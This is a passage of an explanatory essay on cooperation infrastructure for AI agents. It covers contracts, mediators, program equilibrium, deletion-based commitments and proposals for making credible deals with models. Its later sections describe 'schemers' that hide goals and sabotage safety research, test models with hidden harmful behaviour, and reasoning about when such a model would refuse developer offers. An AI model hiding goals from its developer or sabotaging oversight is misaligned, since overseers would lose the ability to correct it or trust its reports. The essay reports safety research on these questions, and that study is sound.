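| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.227 | Not measured |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 0.321 | Not measured |
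| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In theory, contracts, mediators, repetition and the fuller form of reputation can all sustain complete cooperation in these games. But it is also an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject every contract. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, on the Cooperative AI Foundation's website, Tewolde suggests that some arrangements are easier for models to understand. A contract spells out the new incentives, whereas models have to interpret a record of past games. This would also explain why adding the records of past partners made reputation less effective.

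It may also matter that a contract puts everything the model needs into one context. The model playing the game can work out its best move from the payments alone, without predicting how its later calls or later partners will behave.

The ranking is provisional. Tewolde notes that the study tested particular versions of each arrangement, and that contracts and mediators may have done well because the models could vote on proposals. The reputation games gave players no comparable way to agree on what counted as good behaviour. The scores after switching are high partly because the weakest players drop out. GPT-4o, for example, often failed to delegate to a mediator even after working out that delegating was best.

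A high average can also hide large differences between models. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.557, with wide variation, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice".

Contracts seem to help less in more complicated tasks, at least with older models. In *Get It Cooperating*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024) let GPT-4 agents propose contracts that the software enforced. Total rewards rose by 200 per cent in a prisoner's dilemma, 40 per cent in a public goods game, and 33 per cent in a game where agents pick apples that grow back faster if others are left nearby. When the agents could also choose whom to contract with and for how long, they did worse. Yan and colleagues gave the agents a record of past rounds and contracts to read, because the models would otherwise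 have lost that information.

### Who enforces the agreement?

In these experiments, the software enforced every penalty automatically. Outside them, someone has to enforce a contract, and the enforcer may have their own interests. Sun and colleagues point out that a mediator who sees everyone's plans can profit by acting on them first, as some operators of cryptocurrency exchanges and networks do.

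One alternative is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money when its conditions are met. No single party can quietly change the outcome, but the program still depends on the information it receives. If it pays for a completed code review, someone has to report that the review took place, and either side may have a reason to misreport it. The program will also carry out a rule that is badly written. Sun and colleagues cite one exploit that led to a loss of $20 million.

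Leskelä considers agents that pool resources to build a much more capable arbitrator, whose only job is to judge whether they mean what they promise. Building it might take more resources than the agents would gain from the agreements it made possible. A chain of trust takes fewer resources. If agents A and C can't assess each other but both trust B, perhaps because B shares components with A and a history with C, B can vouch for each to the other.

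### Programs that read each other

A player can also commit by publishing a program that determines the player's move. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code and outputs a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes CliqueBot, a simple program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 points each. If one player submits anything else, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium here, although it never is when the players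 choose their moves directly.

CliqueBot is brittle because one extra space in a cooperative partner's code would make it defect. A program called DupocBot avoids this by searching for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit it, because a valid proof guarantees that the other program will cooperate.

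Two DupocBots will cooperate with each other if they can search far enough for a proof, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. If one can prove that a short proof of a statement would make the statement true, then one can prove the statement itself. DupocBot's code ensures that a short proof of mutual cooperation would cause mutual cooperation, so the proof exists and both programs can find it.

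In this game and others, published code can support, as a program equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains. Some of these outcomes are very unequal, so the players still have to agree on one.

Programs are hard to analyse in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. Analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

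Language models have made it easier to predict what a program will do from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84.2 per cent when they scrambled all the names.

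That accuracy could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose you can publish a program that always cooperates or one that always defects, and the other player cooperates if it reads yours as cooperative and defects otherwise. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used payoffs of 3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. With these payoffs, a reader with accuracy q gives you 3q points on average for the cooperative program and 5 − 4q for the defecting one, so the cooperative program earns more when q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. However, the strategies in the test were written to play the game, and a program written to mislead its reader would be harder to judge.

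Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs for ten rounds, seeing the opponent's previous program each time. They told some agents to cooperate honestly, some to deceive and some only to maximise their score. The programs relied on reading the opponent's code most heavily in the first round. After that, the agents mostly adapted between rounds and, in the prisoner's dilemma, settled on simple reciprocal strategies. In a simulation where successful types spread, both honest cooperators and deceivers could persist in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the agents told only to maximise their score took over.

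A submitted program bound these agents for only one round. No model call could change the move during that round, but the agents could rewrite the program before the next one.

Duclaux and colleagues list model weights among the things that could serve as a published program. The other side would also need the operator's instructions and the agent's notes, or a good estimate of the behaviour that all three produce together. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that receive only a belief about the other program. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more accurate information allowed more cooperation.

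### Forgetting as a promise

Forgetting can make one kind of promise more believable, though it usually makes promises harder to keep. Suppose a firm can buy a market report for $400. The report has a 30 per cent chance of being useful, in which case it is worth $1,000. The firm would lose $100 on average by buying it unread, so it won't. If it could read the report first, it would buy only a useful one and gain 0.3 × $600 = $180 on average. But the seller won't show the report to someone who could decline to pay and remember what it said.

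A model call can read a report that is for sale, output "buy" or "don't buy", and end. If the software then deletes the text, no later call can use what the report contained, so the seller doesn't have to trust the buyer's agent to ignore it. In 2024, Nasim Rahaman, Martin Weiss and colleagues built a simulated information market on this principle, in which language-model agents inspected documents for buyers and kept no record of the ones they did not buy.

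The call's answer has to be short, because a page of comments could reveal the report's contents. A yes or no reveals very little. Even a price offer reveals some information, since a high bid shows that the report is valuable.

The seller also needs evidence that the buyer's software deleted the text, and secure hardware can provide some. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into, and it can produce signed evidence of which program is running. In 2025, Matt Stephenson and colleagues analysed what they called NDAI agreements, in which an inventor and an investor send AI agents into such an environment to examine an invention and settle a payment. In their model, the inventor can safely disclose everything if the invention is worth less than the hardware can protect, and part of it if it is worth more. Limits on the agents'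 spending reduce the damage from their mistakes.

Forgetting can also put an agent at a disadvantage. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* observes that a developer negotiating with its model may learn the model's secrets, while the model by default forgets the whole conversation. The developer could reopen talks the next day knowing the lowest offer the model would accept. Redwood Research suggests that developers could earn trust by giving technical guarantees about privacy and deletion, which would keep them from retaining what they learned.

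### Promises to a model

Redwood Research proposes making deals with schemers, which are models that hide goals that conflict with their developer's. The developer would offer to pay such a model for revealing its goals, for example, or for no longer sabotaging safety research. The money would go to a foundation set up to serve the model's interests, and most of it would stay invested until better tools let people check whether the model had kept its side of the deal. The proposal covers models too weak to have much chance of seizing power, because a stronger one might expect to gain more by refusing.

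A model can't sue a company that breaks such a promise. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggests using people as intermediaries. The company would sign contracts with several individuals the model trusts, agreeing to pay them if the model behaved as agreed. Each would promise the model to spend the money as it asked. Courts could enforce the contracts but not the promises to the model, so the model would be relying on the individuals' character. One commenter suggested that an escrow agent hold the money instead, so that the individuals would only have to judge whether the conditions had been met.

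Others would give AI systems legal rights of their own. An article in Lawfare argues that contract rights would let people and AI systems with conflicting goals trade instead of fight. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI expresses more doubt about rights that only protect an AI system's wellbeing, because people can't credibly promise to honour them, especially as AI becomes more capable.

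Critics of Nardo's scheme objected to the idea of paying a model to behave. One commenter worried that people who felt bound by promises to an AI system would be easier to manipulate or blackmail. Another thought that a sufficiently advanced system could always gain more by breaking the deal. Nardo replied that the proposal was meant for models without such an advantage.

### Why a model might not believe the offer

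A developer controls almost everything its model reads, so it can fake a contract, a news report or an email from a trusted person. Researchers routinely test models with invented scenarios. Suppose a model would lose 10 units by revealing its goals in response to an offer, and would gain 100 if the offer were genuine. It should accept if more than 10 per cent of such offers are genuine. If researchers send 50 fake offers for every real one, only about 2 per cent are genuine, and the model should refuse them all, including the real one. It should refuse Omega's request for the same reason if nearly all such requests are fraudulent.

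Researchers have made offers of this kind to models and have not always kept them. *Being honest with AIs* cites an experiment on models with hidden harmful behaviour, in which the researchers did not follow through even when a model confessed. In another experiment, researchers offered Claude a deal if it would reveal its disagreement with its training. They kept their main commitments, but the prompt contained false statements about that training.

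Redwood Research proposes that developers stop faking this type of offer. A developer could also choose a string of text and never lie to a model when that string is in the context. It would block ordinary users from sending the string, so nearly all offers that carried it would be genuine. It could also promise to compensate models for losses caused by fake offers. In the example, full compensation would remove the risk of losing 10 units, so accepting would be worthwhile however rare real offers were.

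Each of these depends on the model believing the developer's policy. If the policy is public, discussion of it may enter the training text of later models, in a volume and variety that would be hard to fake. Nardo argues similarly that an agent working freely on the internet is harder to fool than one that receives only filtered text. But such an agent is also harder to supervise.

### Can one call accept for another?

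Suppose the model believes and accepts the offer. The developer wants the agreement to cover every later call, but the call that accepted it has ended. Redwood Research considers putting the model's own summary of the agreement into later contexts. A later call would then know about the agreement but could overrule the summary, as it could any other note. Training the model on documents about the negotiation would probably work better, because it could put knowledge of the agreement into the weights.

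A developer that can teach a model about a real agreement can use the same method to teach it about an invented one. A later call's memory of a deal is therefore not enough to show that any earlier call accepted one. Redwood Research acknowledges that a developer's efforts to teach its models false facts could damage the developer's credibility.

It is also unclear what reason a later call has to keep the deal. A developer might tell it that a copy with the same weights and goals has agreed, but Redwood Research doubts that a model would always be content to let a model with a very different prompt represent it. Hedden would treat the copy's agreement only as evidence that the deal is good. The prospect of payment gives a stronger reason, provided that the later call wants what the foundation would buy and expects that breaking the deal would put that purchase at risk.

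A model's consent can also depend on chance. If a model accepts an offer in 10 per cent of runs, a developer who asks 30 times has a 96 per cent chance of getting at least one acceptance. That acceptance would reveal little about how the model would behave in other calls. The developer would learn more by measuring how often the model accepts across varied prompts, and whether it keeps to the deal in later calls where it is told about it.

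Successor models are even further removed. A commenter on *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* objected that a promise to behave well from 2026 to 2028 requires an agent with the same identity and intentions throughout, and Nardo agreed that current models are nothing like that. Redwood Research suggests that developers might deliberately vary their training so that successive models are less likely to share the same hidden goals. A successor with different goals would have less reason to honour its predecessor's deal, because the payment would serve the predecessor's goals. The developer could train the successor to comply anyway, but the successor would be keeping an agreement it never accepted.
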